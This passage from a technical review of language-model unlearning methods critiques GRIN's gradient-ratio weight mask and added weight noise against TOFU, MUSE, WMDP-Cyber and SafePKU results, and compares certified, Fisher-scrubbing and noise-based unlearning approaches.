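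The assistants can be simple n-gram models, which predict a word from the few before it and take up about 20 megabytes. These worked roughly as well as assistants based on Mistral-7B, so training an assistant only on the retain set doesn't have to mean retraining the full model, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on published models already trained on the TOFU and MUSE-News data. When forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, Grad-Diff scored 0.39 on the truth-ratio measure for retained authors, 0.73 for world facts and 0.75 for real authors. Selective Unlearning with Mistral assistants scored 0.48, 0.57 and 0.67, so it protected the other invented authors better and real-world knowledge worse. On MUSE-News, the score for retained knowledge rose only from 0.17 to 0.19 or 0.20, depending on the assistants, compared with 0.55 before unlearning. Forgetting was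 almost complete in every case. These figures support a smaller and less consistent gain in utility than the remarkable one Wan and colleagues describe.

### What this means for GRIN

All the examples in GRIN's forget set contribute to its forget gradient, including repetitive or marginal ones, and so do uninformative words such as "the" and "genre". (*SIMU*, by Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), also has "influence" in its full title without ranking examples. It refers to second-order updates of selected neurons.)

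GRIN's idea could be extended to examples, though. If $g_j$ is the gradient on forget example $j$, a per-example gradient ratio might be

$$\rho_j = \frac{|g_j \cdot G_f|}{|g_j \cdot G_r| + \epsilon}$$

where $G_f$ and $G_r$ are the average forget and retain gradients. The top estimates how much a step on this example changes the forget loss, and the bottom how much it changes the retain loss. None of the selection methods above uses such a ratio. RapidUn comes closest, but it subtracts the two influences instead of dividing them, and the results can be quite different. Suppose one example has an influence of 10 on the forget set and 8 on the retain set, while another has 1 and 0.1. The difference favours the first example, 2 to 0.9, and the ratio favours the second, 10 to 1.25.

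The difference has the advantage of accounting for signs. If unlearning an example would improve the retained answers, its influence on the retain set is negative and RapidUn's basic score rises. The ratio above would penalise that example, just as GRIN's score penalises a weight whose retain gradient has the opposite sign. A ratio would also be unstable when the dot product with the retain gradient is near zero.

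The choice of retain examples already affects GRIN through the denominator of its score, so the mask protects only what the retain set represents. Suppose a weight has a forget gradient of 0.5. If the retain set consists of text about other invented authors, the retain gradient might be 0.4, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the score would be about 1.2. If the retain set consists of general text unrelated to authors, the retain gradient might be 0.01 and the score would be 25. The weight could be frozen in the first case and among the first to receive noise in the second.

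RASLIK's kind of retain set could be particularly unhelpful here because it favours examples whose gradients point away from the forget gradient. If the retain and forget gradients were exactly opposite, every weight with a nonzero gradient would have the same plain ratio. The same would happen on TOFU if fine-tuning had reached an exact minimum. GRACE's projection is meant to give retain gradients at right angles to the forget gradient, but these don't guarantee a useful score either, because the score ignores the gradients' signs.

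Some evidence suggests that the similarity between the retain and forget sets matters for unlearning in general. Zhao and colleagues varied how closely the text of the retain examples resembled that of the forget examples, while keeping the number of examples fixed. With equal weights, moving from the least to the most similar retain set raised perplexity on Llama-3-8B from 45.2 to 48.5 and the attack rate from 0.24 to 0.34. With RapidUn's weights, perplexity rose only from 44.4 to 45.1 and the attack rate from 0.15 to 0.17. GRIN might be more or less sensitive, because changing its retain set changes both the mask and the fine-tuning that follows.

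## Adding noise to the selected weights

Once GRIN has selected its weights, it adds a random number to each of them before fine-tuning begins. Anjarlekar and Pombra present this noise as a separate improvement, and they also test it with WAGLE's mask and with no mask. Their tables include paired results with and without noise, so readers can check whether the noise helps and whether the pattern fits the paper's explanation.

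### The procedure

For each weight $i$ that the mask selects, GRIN draws a number $\xi_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and sets

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \xi_i$$

It does this only once. The variance is the same for every selected weight, whatever the weight's own size or score. Fine-tuning with PO, NPO or Grad-Diff then repeats the step

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{unlearn}}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

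for the selected weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (This is plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use Adam.)

Suppose the mask selects weights B and C from the earlier example, so A and D never change. B is 0.020 and C is −0.013, and their noise draws are −0.011 and 0.006. Fine-tuning then starts from 0.009 and −0.007, and no term in the loss explicitly pulls the two weights back to their old values.

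Anjarlekar and Pombra tried variances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01. They don't report which variance they used for any result, or which score they used to choose it. Each published figure is an average of three runs, but they don't report how much the runs differed.

### The argument from small gradients

Anjarlekar and Pombra say they add noise because the model has already been trained on both the forget set and the retain set. Its loss is low, so its gradients are small, and they argue that this prevents unlearning from making effective updates.

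The size of the effect is easy to work out at the model's output. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, give the standard formula for the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits:

$$\nabla_z L = p - e_y$$

Here $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_y$ has a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The size of the gradient at the correct token's logit is therefore one minus that token's probability. The TOFU model starts with a keyword confidence of 0.97 on the forget set, so a typical keyword has a gradient of about 0.03 at its logit. If noise lowered the probability to 0.5, the gradient would be 0.5, about 17 times as large.

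Gradients are small at the start of a Grad-Diff run, but they grow without added noise as the probability of the true answer falls, so the problem mostly corrects itself. Garg and colleagues show that under gradient ascent the gradient does not shrink towards zero as the loss approaches its maximum, and they attribute the instability of Grad-Diff to the resulting growth of weights and gradients. Small gradients are also less of a problem for Adam, because it evens out step sizes, unless 16-bit arithmetic rounds the gradients to zero.

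Anjarlekar and Pombra also mention the vanishing gradient problem, in which the training signal weakens as it passes back through many layers. This is a separate problem because it can occur even when the loss is high. They don't report gradient sizes in any layer before or after adding noise, so their results don't show whether either problem was present.

The argument fails for the forget term in PO, whose target is a refusal that the TOFU model hardly ever gives. If the refusal's first token has a probability of 0.01, the gradient at its logit already has a magnitude of 0.99, so PO doesn't need noise to create a large gradient. Yet the main TOFU results and all the SafePKU results use PO.

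NPO is harder to predict, because the factor $W$, which multiplies its gradient, shrinks as the true answer becomes less likely. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and noise lowers the probability of each from 0.97 to 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.003 and the gradient at each logit shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still 0.68 and the gradient grows to 0.34. Anjarlekar and Pombra don't report $\beta$ or say whether they copied the frozen reference model before or after adding the noise. If they copied it afterwards, $W$ would start at 1 as usual.

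### TOFU with and without noise

If small gradients were the obstacle, noise should help Grad-Diff a lot and PO very little. The table gives ROUGE scores before and after adding noise when the model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. Anjarlekar and Pombra treat lower scores as better on the forget set and higher scores as better on the retain set.

| Loss | Weights trained | Forget set | Retain set |
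|---|---|---|---|
| PO | All | 0.084 → 0.072 | 0.908 → 0.915 |
| PO | WAGLE's mask | 0.114 → 0.074 | 0.942 → 0.929 |
| PO | Gradient-ratio mask | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.956 → 0.956 |
| Grad-Diff | All | 0.520 → 0.528 | 0.736 → 0.720 |
| Grad-Diff | WAGLE's mask | 0.600 → 0.490 | 0.775 → 0.642 |
| Grad-Diff | Gradient-ratio mask | 0.710 → 0.722 | 0.840 → 0.842 |
| NPO | All | 0.017 → 0.033 | 0.465 → 0.605 |
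| NPO | WAGLE's mask | 0.045 → 0.045 | 0.387 → 0.409 |
| NPO | Gradient-ratio mask | 0.310 → 0.390 | 0.520 → 0.550 |

The results are nearly the opposite of the expected pattern. Noise increased forgetting in all three PO runs, though by only 0.003 for the gradient-ratio mask. With Grad-Diff, where the argument about gradients is strongest, noise slightly reduced forgetting for two of the three choices of weights.

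The exception is Grad-Diff with WAGLE's mask, which forgot much more with noise but also lost much more utility. The share of key facts it gave correctly about retained authors fell from 0.665 to 0.45. A longer run or a higher learning rate might well have produced the same trade-off.

With NPO, noise improved retention in all three cases, most of all when every weight was trained. It weakened forgetting in two cases and left it unchanged in the third. With the gradient-ratio mask, keyword accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.07 to 0.12 and keyword confidence from 0.36 to 0.47. One possible explanation is that noise raises the retain loss, so more of the early training goes into repairing the retained answers, while $W$ weakens the unlearning update for any forget answers that the noise has already damaged. Whether GRIN's higher forget score with NPO is a failure depends on the target score.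 Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 before it learned about the authors, and GRIN's 0.39 is slightly closer to that than 0.31 is.

Noise therefore left the model at least as good on both measures in only three of the nine pairs. Anjarlekar and Pombra write that noise "consistently enhances forgetting across baselines", which is true of ROUGE and keyword accuracy in their PO table but not in the other two tables. Even with PO, the truth-ratio measure got slightly worse for both masks, rising from 0.366 to 0.374 for WAGLE's mask and from 0.367 to 0.374 for the gradient-ratio mask.

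For smaller forget sets, the tables show the effect of noise only for the gradient-ratio mask, which they compare with GRIN using PO. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, noise lowered forget ROUGE from 0.06 to 0.04 and raised retain ROUGE from 0.77 to 0.91. Training all the weights without noise scored 0.89 on the retain set and a random mask scored 0.90, so the gradient-ratio mask without noise was unusually poor here, and adding noise raised its score to about the same level as the others. The forget set contains just 40 questions, so one bad run could account for much of the gap.

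At 5%, forget ROUGE got worse with noise, rising from 0.061 to 0.086, while retain ROUGE improved from 0.927 to 0.949. The improvement is unreliable because GRIN's row is identical to the random mask's row in all ten columns for retained authors, real authors and world facts. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places on ten scores, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. It is unclear from the table which method the figures belong to.

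### Cyber knowledge and toxicity

On WMDP-Cyber, the noise gave GRIN its clearest gain. The table shows percentages, again without and with noise.

| Loss | Weights trained | Cyber questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | All | 28.2 → 27.5 | 57.1 → 57.4 |
| NPO | WAGLE's mask | 27.4 → 29.0 | 56.2 → 56.8 |
| NPO | Gradient-ratio mask | 28.0 → 26.0 | 57.0 → 57.7 |
| Grad-Diff | Gradient-ratio mask | 26.1 → 25.2 | 58.2 → 58.0 |

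With NPO and the gradient-ratio mask, the model forgot more and kept slightly more of its general knowledge. However, there are about 2,000 cyber questions, so each accuracy has a sampling error of around one percentage point. A two-point change is therefore weak evidence at best, and with WAGLE's mask, accuracy changed by almost as much in the wrong direction.

The argument about small gradients is also weaker here than on TOFU. Zephyr learned about cyberattacks from ordinary text during its original training, rather than by memorising a short list of answers. Its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is about 10 per word. If its perplexity on the cybersecurity corpus is similar, the model typically gives the next word a probability nearer to 0.1 than to 0.97, so the gradients at the logits are already large.

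On SafePKU, adding noise harmed Zephyr. Perplexity on WikiText was 9.77 before unlearning, 34.67 after unlearning with the gradient-ratio mask alone, and 43.3 with the mask and noise. Accuracy also fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 0.52 to 0.50 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and from 0.28 to 0.25 on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. Noise did reduce the toxic rate on the forget data from 1.3% to zero, but the rate on a second set of harmful prompts stayed at 1%.

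The Llama-2 model showed almost no effect. Perplexity went from 29.60 to 29.83, no accuracy changed by more than 0.01, and the toxic rate on the forget data was zero either way. (The text and the table captions in the paper disagree about which results belong to which model. The figures here follow the captions, which agree better with the two models' scores elsewhere.)

### How large the noise is

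Anjarlekar and Pombra call noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 "small", but that depends on the size of the weights. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted curves to the absolute weights of 12 published models. For Pythia-6.9B, which is similar in size to Llama-2-7B, the average fitted scale over the attention-output and feed-forward matrices was 0.0149. For Gaussian weights, this scale is 0.8875 times the standard deviation, which would make the standard deviation of the weights about 0.017.

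Treating the weights as Gaussian is reasonable. Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, found that 99.51% of the weights in LLaMA-7B, Llama-2's predecessor, lie within three standard deviations of their average, compared with 99.7% for an exact Gaussian. *WaterSIC* (2026) reports a close Gaussian fit for the feed-forward matrices of several Llama models. It is less certain that the figure of 0.017 applies to Llama-2-7B, since Ding found that the scale varies nearly tenfold between model families.

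Now consider one unit in a layer with 4,096 inputs. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent and have a typical size of 1, the sum has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{4096}\times 0.017 \approx 1.1$$

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a fraction $f$ of the weights disturbs this sum by about

$$\sqrt{4096 f}\;\sigma$$

The table gives this disturbance for the smallest and largest masks in the TOFU search and for all the weights. The last two rows go below the published range, for a reason explained shortly.

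| Standard deviation | Variance | 20% of weights | 80% of weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0029 | 0.0057 | 0.0064 |

The largest published variance would add noise much larger than the signal of 1.1 to the output of every unit. Even the smallest would disturb the signal by about a quarter with a 20% mask, and by more than half if noise were added to all the weights, and this would happen in every layer.

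Research on quantisation suggests how much error in its weights a language model can tolerate. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024) show in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* that, for small errors, perplexity rises in proportion to the relative squared error of the weights, which is the sum of the squared changes divided by the sum of the squared weights. They estimate how sensitive each layer is by adding Gaussian noise to it, so the comparison with GRIN is fairly direct.

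Storing Gaussian weights at 3 bits each, with the eight values placed optimally, produces a relative squared error of about 0.035. The error is smaller at 3.25 bits, but at that precision the two-dimensional version of Malinovskii and colleagues' method still raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.6 to 7.1 and lowered its MMLU score from 65.4% to 57.6%. GRIN's smallest published variance would produce an error of about 0.07 with a 20% mask and 0.35 if noise were added to all the weights.

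Fine-tuning could repair some of this damage, but probably not by returning the weights to their original values. The highest learning rate in the search is 0.00005, and training on WMDP-Cyber stops after at most 500 steps. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move about 0.025 if every step went in the same direction, which is less than the typical displacement for the two larger variances. In certified unlearning, where the noise must be large enough to support a mathematical guarantee, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that noise can dominate the gradient signal and that later fine-tuning does not fully restore accuracy.

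GRIN's results show hardly any such damage. With noise on every weight and NPO training, Zephyr scored 57.4% on MMLU, slightly higher than without noise. With noise on every weight and PO training, the TOFU model scored 0.90 on world facts, the same as before unlearning. Its keyword confidence on the forget set was also 0.90, although PO could not have directly restored those answers because it never trains the model on them.

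These results are hard to reconcile with a relative squared error of 0.35. The most likely explanation is that 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 are standard deviations mislabeled as variances. PyTorch, which Anjarlekar and Pombra use, takes a standard deviation when it generates Gaussian noise, so the mistake would be easy to make. With a standard deviation of 0.001 on all the weights, the relative squared error would be about 0.0035, lower than that of good 4-bit storage. This is an inference from the results, and anyone trying to reproduce GRIN would need to check it, because the noise differs in size by a factor of 10 to 100 between the two readings.

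The size also matters because the gradient-ratio score is a poor guide to the damage that noise does. A random change is equally likely to go up or down, so its first-order effect on the loss averages out to zero. What remains on average is the second-order term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_r] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{mask}} H_{ii}$$

where $H_{ii}$ is again the curvature of the retain loss. The score ignores curvature, so the mask can easily include weights at a sharp minimum, where noise is especially harmful. Very small noise avoids the problem, but it also does less to change the gradients.

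### What else might explain the gains

The simplest alternative to the argument about gradients is that the noise might directly erase part of what the model stores about the answers it should forget. The noise would also damage some retained answers, but the retain loss would then repair only those. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) adds noise to the weights for this purpose, together with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

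The keyword confidence scores suggest that erasure doesn't explain GRIN's TOFU results. If the noise had broken the stored answers, confidence in the forgotten keywords should have dropped sharply. With PO and the gradient-ratio mask, it went from 0.956 without noise to 0.948 with it, and with Grad-Diff it rose from 0.865 to 0.873. It dropped substantially only with WAGLE's mask and Grad-Diff, from 0.78 to 0.62, and there the noise also hurt performance on the retained authors.

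Alternatively, noise might move the model out of a flat region of the loss, where ordinary training makes slow progress. This is a broader version of Anjarlekar and Pombra's reason. But a change $\xi$ in the weights changes the gradient by about $H\xi$, and the entries of $H$ are small in a flat region, so noise changes the gradient least in the directions where a push is most needed. Also, if a faster start were the only benefit, a run without noise should catch up given more steps.

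The gains could also come from having one more setting to tune. Suppose the search without noise covers two learning rates, two numbers of epochs and four mask sizes, for 16 combinations. Trying three noise levels for each makes 48. If all the combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 48 would still beat the best of 16 by nearly half a standard deviation on average. This explanation fits the mixed results at least as well as erasure or escape from a flat region does, because a search that favours one measure can easily make another worse. Noise could still have a real effect in some settings, such as NPO with all the weights, where retain ROUGE rose by 0.14.

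An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the mask, learning rate and number of steps fixed and saving the noise $\xi$. Before any fine-tuning, the experimenters would measure the forget loss, the retain loss and the gradients in each layer. They could adapt a test from *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which adds Gaussian noise of increasing size to Pythia models and finds the level at which the loss has risen by 0.5. Running this test on GRIN's selected weights, once with the forget loss and once with the retain loss, would show whether the noise damages the unwanted knowledge first.

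The experimenters would then fine-tune the noisy model and subtract $\xi$ from its weights. This removes the added noise but keeps all the changes that training made. If the extra forgetting disappears, the noise was probably erasing the answers directly. If it remains, the noise must have changed the course of training, and the gradient measurements would show whether larger gradients are a plausible reason. Subtraction is a clean test only when the noise is small, because changes made during training with large noise may not work once that noise is removed.

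To allow for tuning, the runs without noise would need as many attempts as the runs with noise, for example by varying the random seed instead of the noise level. The experimenters would choose settings using one group of TOFU authors and report scores on another. Anjarlekar and Pombra report that one unlearning run and its evaluation take about an hour on eight A100 processors, so ten seeds each for GRIN and for the same mask without noise would take less than a day.

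## Other uses of noise in unlearning

GRIN adds noise to make the training that follows work better. Other unlearning methods use noise to hide the traces that forgotten data leave in the weights, or to destroy stored information before training repairs the rest of the model. The amount of noise needed and the utility lost depend heavily on the purpose of the noise.

### Hiding what unlearning leaves behind

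An unlearned model can be very close to a retrained one and still reveal that it was trained on the forgotten data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight. That weight stays at exactly zero if the example was never in the data, so if unlearning leaves it at 0.001, anyone who inspects the model can tell that the example was there.

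Noise hides this clue, because a weight of 0.001 proves nothing if a model that never saw the example could easily have the same value. The formal version borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about its input data. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ a reference model made without the forget set, both partly random. Unlearning satisfies an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee if, for every set $O$ of possible models,

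$$\Pr[U\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in O]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in O]+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, either procedure is at most about 1.65 times as likely as the other to produce a model in any given set, apart from the small allowance $\delta$ for rare outcomes. Someone guessing which of two equally likely procedures produced a given model would be right at most about 62% of the time.

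The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to add Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the greatest possible distance between the full weight vectors of the two models before noise is added. If the sensitivity is 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.97 per weight. For a model with seven billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 81,000. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.017, as estimated in the previous section, their vector has a length of only about 1,400, so the noise would destroy the model.

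Hiding a distance of 0.1 takes this much noise because the direction in which the two models differ is unknown. The noise along that direction has to be about ten times as large as the gap, so the method adds the same amount in every direction, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights.

### Certified methods and the models they were tried on

Guo and colleagues keep the sensitivity tiny by working with linear classifiers, whose training loss has a single minimum. They remove an example with a Newton step, which uses the Hessian to move the weights almost to the new minimum. This leaves a small gradient, which they mask by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training, instead of adding noise to the finished weights.

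For a logistic regression with 100,001 training examples and a regularisation strength of 0.01, their general bound on the leftover gradient is 0.1. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as above, each coefficient of the random term needs a standard deviation of about 0.98. Because the loss curves steeply, the random term moves a typical weight by about 0.001 or less. This is enough to mask the leftover error in the weights, which is at most about 0.0001.

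The errors add up over successive removals. After ten, the same noise gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 5 instead of 0.5, and $e^5$ is about 148, so the guarantee is very weak. Inverting the Hessian also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, which would rule out large models even if their loss were convex.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add noise at every step of both training and unlearning. Noisy training never settles on one set of weights, but wanders around a region. The region for the full data and the region for the retained data largely overlap, and continuing the noisy training on the retained data moves the model from one to the other. Chien and colleagues prove that the remaining difference shrinks exponentially:

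$$\varepsilon_K\le \varepsilon_0\,e^{-cK}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the difference before unlearning, $K$ is the number of unlearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. The difference $\varepsilon$ is a Rényi divergence, which converts to the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ form. If $c$ were 0.1, 23 steps would reduce the difference tenfold. The initial difference also shrinks as the training set grows, so one example out of millions should be easy to remove.

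The theory covers non-convex losses, which neural networks have, but some of its constants are unknown or only loosely bounded in the non-convex case. Chien and colleagues therefore ran their experiments only on logistic regression, where they report a better balance of privacy, utility and computation than an earlier certified method. Their guarantee also requires noise during the original training, so a developer could not apply it to an existing model such as Llama-2.

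Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, remove that requirement. Their method works on a model trained in any way and makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. It first shrinks the whole weight vector to a maximum length $C_0$ and then fine-tunes on the retain set with noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\big(\text{clip}(g_t, C_1)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\xi_t$$

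The retain gradient $g_t$ is clipped to a maximum length $C_1$, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the weight decay and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The two limits cap how far apart two starting models can be and how much further one step can separate them, so no knowledge of the loss is needed.

A model recovers more easily from many small doses of noise than from one large dose, because a training step follows each small dose. With $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0.00001$, both limits equal to 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, a single dose would need a standard deviation of 9.7 per weight. The simplified formula in the paper gives 0.64 at each of 1,000 steps, which adds up to about twice as much noise as the single dose.

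Koloskova and colleagues tested this on a network of about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one of 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10 images, forgetting a random 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase of the run they plot, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. The method reached 50% accuracy after 23 epochs, compared with 25 for a single dose of noise and 30 for retraining. They also unlearned from a three-layer network on top of a frozen ResNet-18 trained only on public data. There the method gained little over retraining on CIFAR-100, taking 32 epochs rather than 34 to reach 60% accuracy.

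Even the larger savings may come from the unlearning procedure rather than from anything the original model had learned. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* notes that this kind of certificate holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If unlearning a trained model fails to reach a given accuracy only 1% of the time, the same procedure applied to random weights fails at most about 2.7% of the time when $\varepsilon=1$, so a random start would do nearly as well.

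The settings printed for the plotted CIFAR-10 run fit this explanation. The weight decay halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of their original values remains.

The same paper tries noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of fine-tuning. To address this, the paper divides the weight space into orthogonal blocks and perturbs one block at a time. The noise per coordinate is unchanged, but with ten equal blocks the noise vector at each step is about a third as long.

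It also replaces the worst-case distance between starting models with an estimate of how far a trained model actually lies from a retrained one. When forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, this version reached 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. That time excludes the ten pairs of training runs used to estimate the distance. The certificate is only as reliable as this estimate, which would be impractical to obtain for a developer who lacks the compute to retrain a language model even once. The largest networks tested were ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, which have millions of weights, while large language models have billions.

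A certificate doesn't guarantee a useful model either. Koloskova and colleagues define certified unlearning by comparing the unlearned model with the result of running the same procedure on a retrained model. A procedure that replaced all the weights with random numbers would satisfy this definition perfectly, because its output would not depend on the training data.

### Why GRIN's noise carries no guarantee

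GRIN does not limit the distance between its starting model and a retrained one, so there is no sensitivity to put into the Gaussian formula. Solving the formula for that distance shows that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight could hide a total distance of only about 0.001 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.00001$. In 16-bit arithmetic, two models would be that far apart if about 4,600 weights near 0.02 differed by the smallest possible step. If all seven billion weights differed by 0.00001 on average, the distance would be at least 0.8.

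More noise would not solve the problem, because the mask leaves some weights untouched. Suppose a frozen weight is 0.0200 in the original model and 0.0199 in a retrained one. GRIN would leave both values unchanged, so someone could tell from this weight alone which model GRIN was applied to, and no guarantee with $\delta$ below 1 would hold.

Certified methods can fine-tune freely on retained data after adding noise, because processing that never uses the forgotten data cannot reveal anything new about it. GRIN's fine-tuning, however, computes a loss on the forget set, and its choice of weights also depends on the forget gradients. GRIN can still work in practice, but its noise has to be judged by experiment.

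### Erasing and repairing

A method that makes no formal promise can put its noise where it does the least harm. Fisher scrubbing, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed in 2019 for image classifiers, adds noise once and gives each weight a different amount. The previous section showed that the average damage from noise depends on the curvature of the retain loss. Fisher information on the retain set, $F_i$, can stand in for that curvature, so noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ costs about $\tfrac12\sigma_i^2F_i$. If unlearning has left an error of size $h$ in the weight, the noise leaves $h^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$ of distinguishable difference between the two models. With a constant $\lambda$ to set the exchange rate between the two, the best amount of noise follows from

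$$\min_{\sigma_i}\;\tfrac12\sigma_i^2F_i+\lambda\frac{h^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_i=\left(\frac{\lambda h^2}{F_i}\right)^{1/4}$$

A weight with a ten-thousandth of another's Fisher information therefore gets ten times as much noise. For the four invented weights from earlier, with the squared retain gradient as the Fisher information, noise of 0.001 on A would mean 0.003 on B, 0.03 on C and 0.095 on D. GRIN would give the same amount to every weight in its mask and none to the others. Fisher scrubbing makes better use of the retain data in setting the noise for each weight, but it ignores the forget gradient, so the nearly inert weight D gets the most noise.

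Another way to erase an example is to add noise to the weights and then train on the retained data to repair the damage selectively. Suppose a model with two weights outputs $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. The retained example has input $(1,0)$ and answer 2, and the example to forget has input $(0,1)$ and answer 3. The trained weights are $(2,3)$. Noise might change them to $(2.1,\,2.9)$, and training on the retained example would restore the first weight to 2 but leave the second at 2.9. The model's answer to the example it should forget would still be almost right. To erase that answer, the noise would have to be about as large as the stored value.

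Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, study this situation, in which a model has enough weights to fit all its training data exactly. The loss gradients on both sets are then zero, and they prove that an update made of those gradients plus random noise only adds the noise. They instead look for the simplest model that still fits the retained data, which in the example means setting the second weight to zero. To find it, they move the weights only in directions that leave the model's outputs on the retained data unchanged to first order.

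This gives some support to Anjarlekar and Pombra's argument that small gradients hinder unlearning. However, the theorem covers only a single update from the trained weights, while GRIN computes new gradients after adding noise. The theorem also assumes an exact fit, which real fine-tuning does not reach.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* spreads the noise over the whole unlearning run. At each step it computes

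$$\theta_t=\alpha\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,n_t-\eta\,G_r+c\,\eta\,G_f$$

where $n_t$ is a fresh set of random weights of the kind used to start training, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The paper describes the first two terms as gradual re-initialisation, and claims that without the gradients they would eventually turn a trained model into one with the usual random starting weights.

The two terms would produce much smaller weights than a normal initialisation, because averaging many independent draws cancels most of the noise. The standard deviation settles at $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)}$ times that of a normal initialisation, which is about 2% for $\alpha=0.999$. The two terms therefore act mostly as weight decay. The main experiments do not test decay without noise, so they can't show how much the noise itself contributes.

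The combination does help on images. In a test of unlearning a random 30% of a ResNet50's TinyImageNet training images, fine-tuning on the retain set alone left 60.9% accuracy on the forget set. Adding decay and noise lowered this to 50.8%, closer to the retrained model's 47.0%. Accuracy on the retain set fell only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.1%, though the retrained model reached 93.0%. Adding gradient ascent as well brought no further improvement.

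The paper's new measure, relearning convergence delay, tracks the unlearned model's loss as it is trained on the forget set again. It sums, over all steps, the gap between that loss and the loss of a model fully trained on the set. A higher total is meant to show that the information is harder to recover. However, the total depends on the initial gap as well as the speed of relearning. If the gap halves at every step, the total approaches 8 for a model that starts with a gap of 4 and 4 for a model that starts with a gap of 2, although both relearn at the same rate.

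The noisy versions scored well on this measure for image classifiers, but not for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table shows the results of adding the researchers' components to two existing methods, ESD and SalUn, to stop the model from generating nude images. The nudity score is the share of images that a detector flagged. Lower nudity scores and higher delays are better.

| Method | Nudity score | Relearning delay |
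|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538 |
| ESD with decay and noise | 0.224 | 524 |
| ESD with decay, noise and gradient ascent | 0.330 | 517 |
| SalUn | 0.500 | 530 |
| SalUn with decay and noise | 0.272 | 525 |
| SalUn with decay, noise and gradient ascent | 0.250 | 507 |

Decay and noise nearly halved the nudity score in both cases. The method is also designed to delay relearning, but the models relearned slightly faster in every comparison, with the delay changing by at most 5%. The paper suggests that the Adam optimiser is responsible, since the method's theory assumes plain gradient descent. That theory also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neither kind of network has.

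Noise can also be trained after it is added. A developer who has no retain data can use Fisher information on the forget set to choose weights in each layer, add random noise to them, and then train the noise to raise the forget loss. The trained noise is in effect a weight update with a random starting point. Its effect on utility depends on how well the choice of weights protects the rest of the model, because there is no retain loss to correct any damage.

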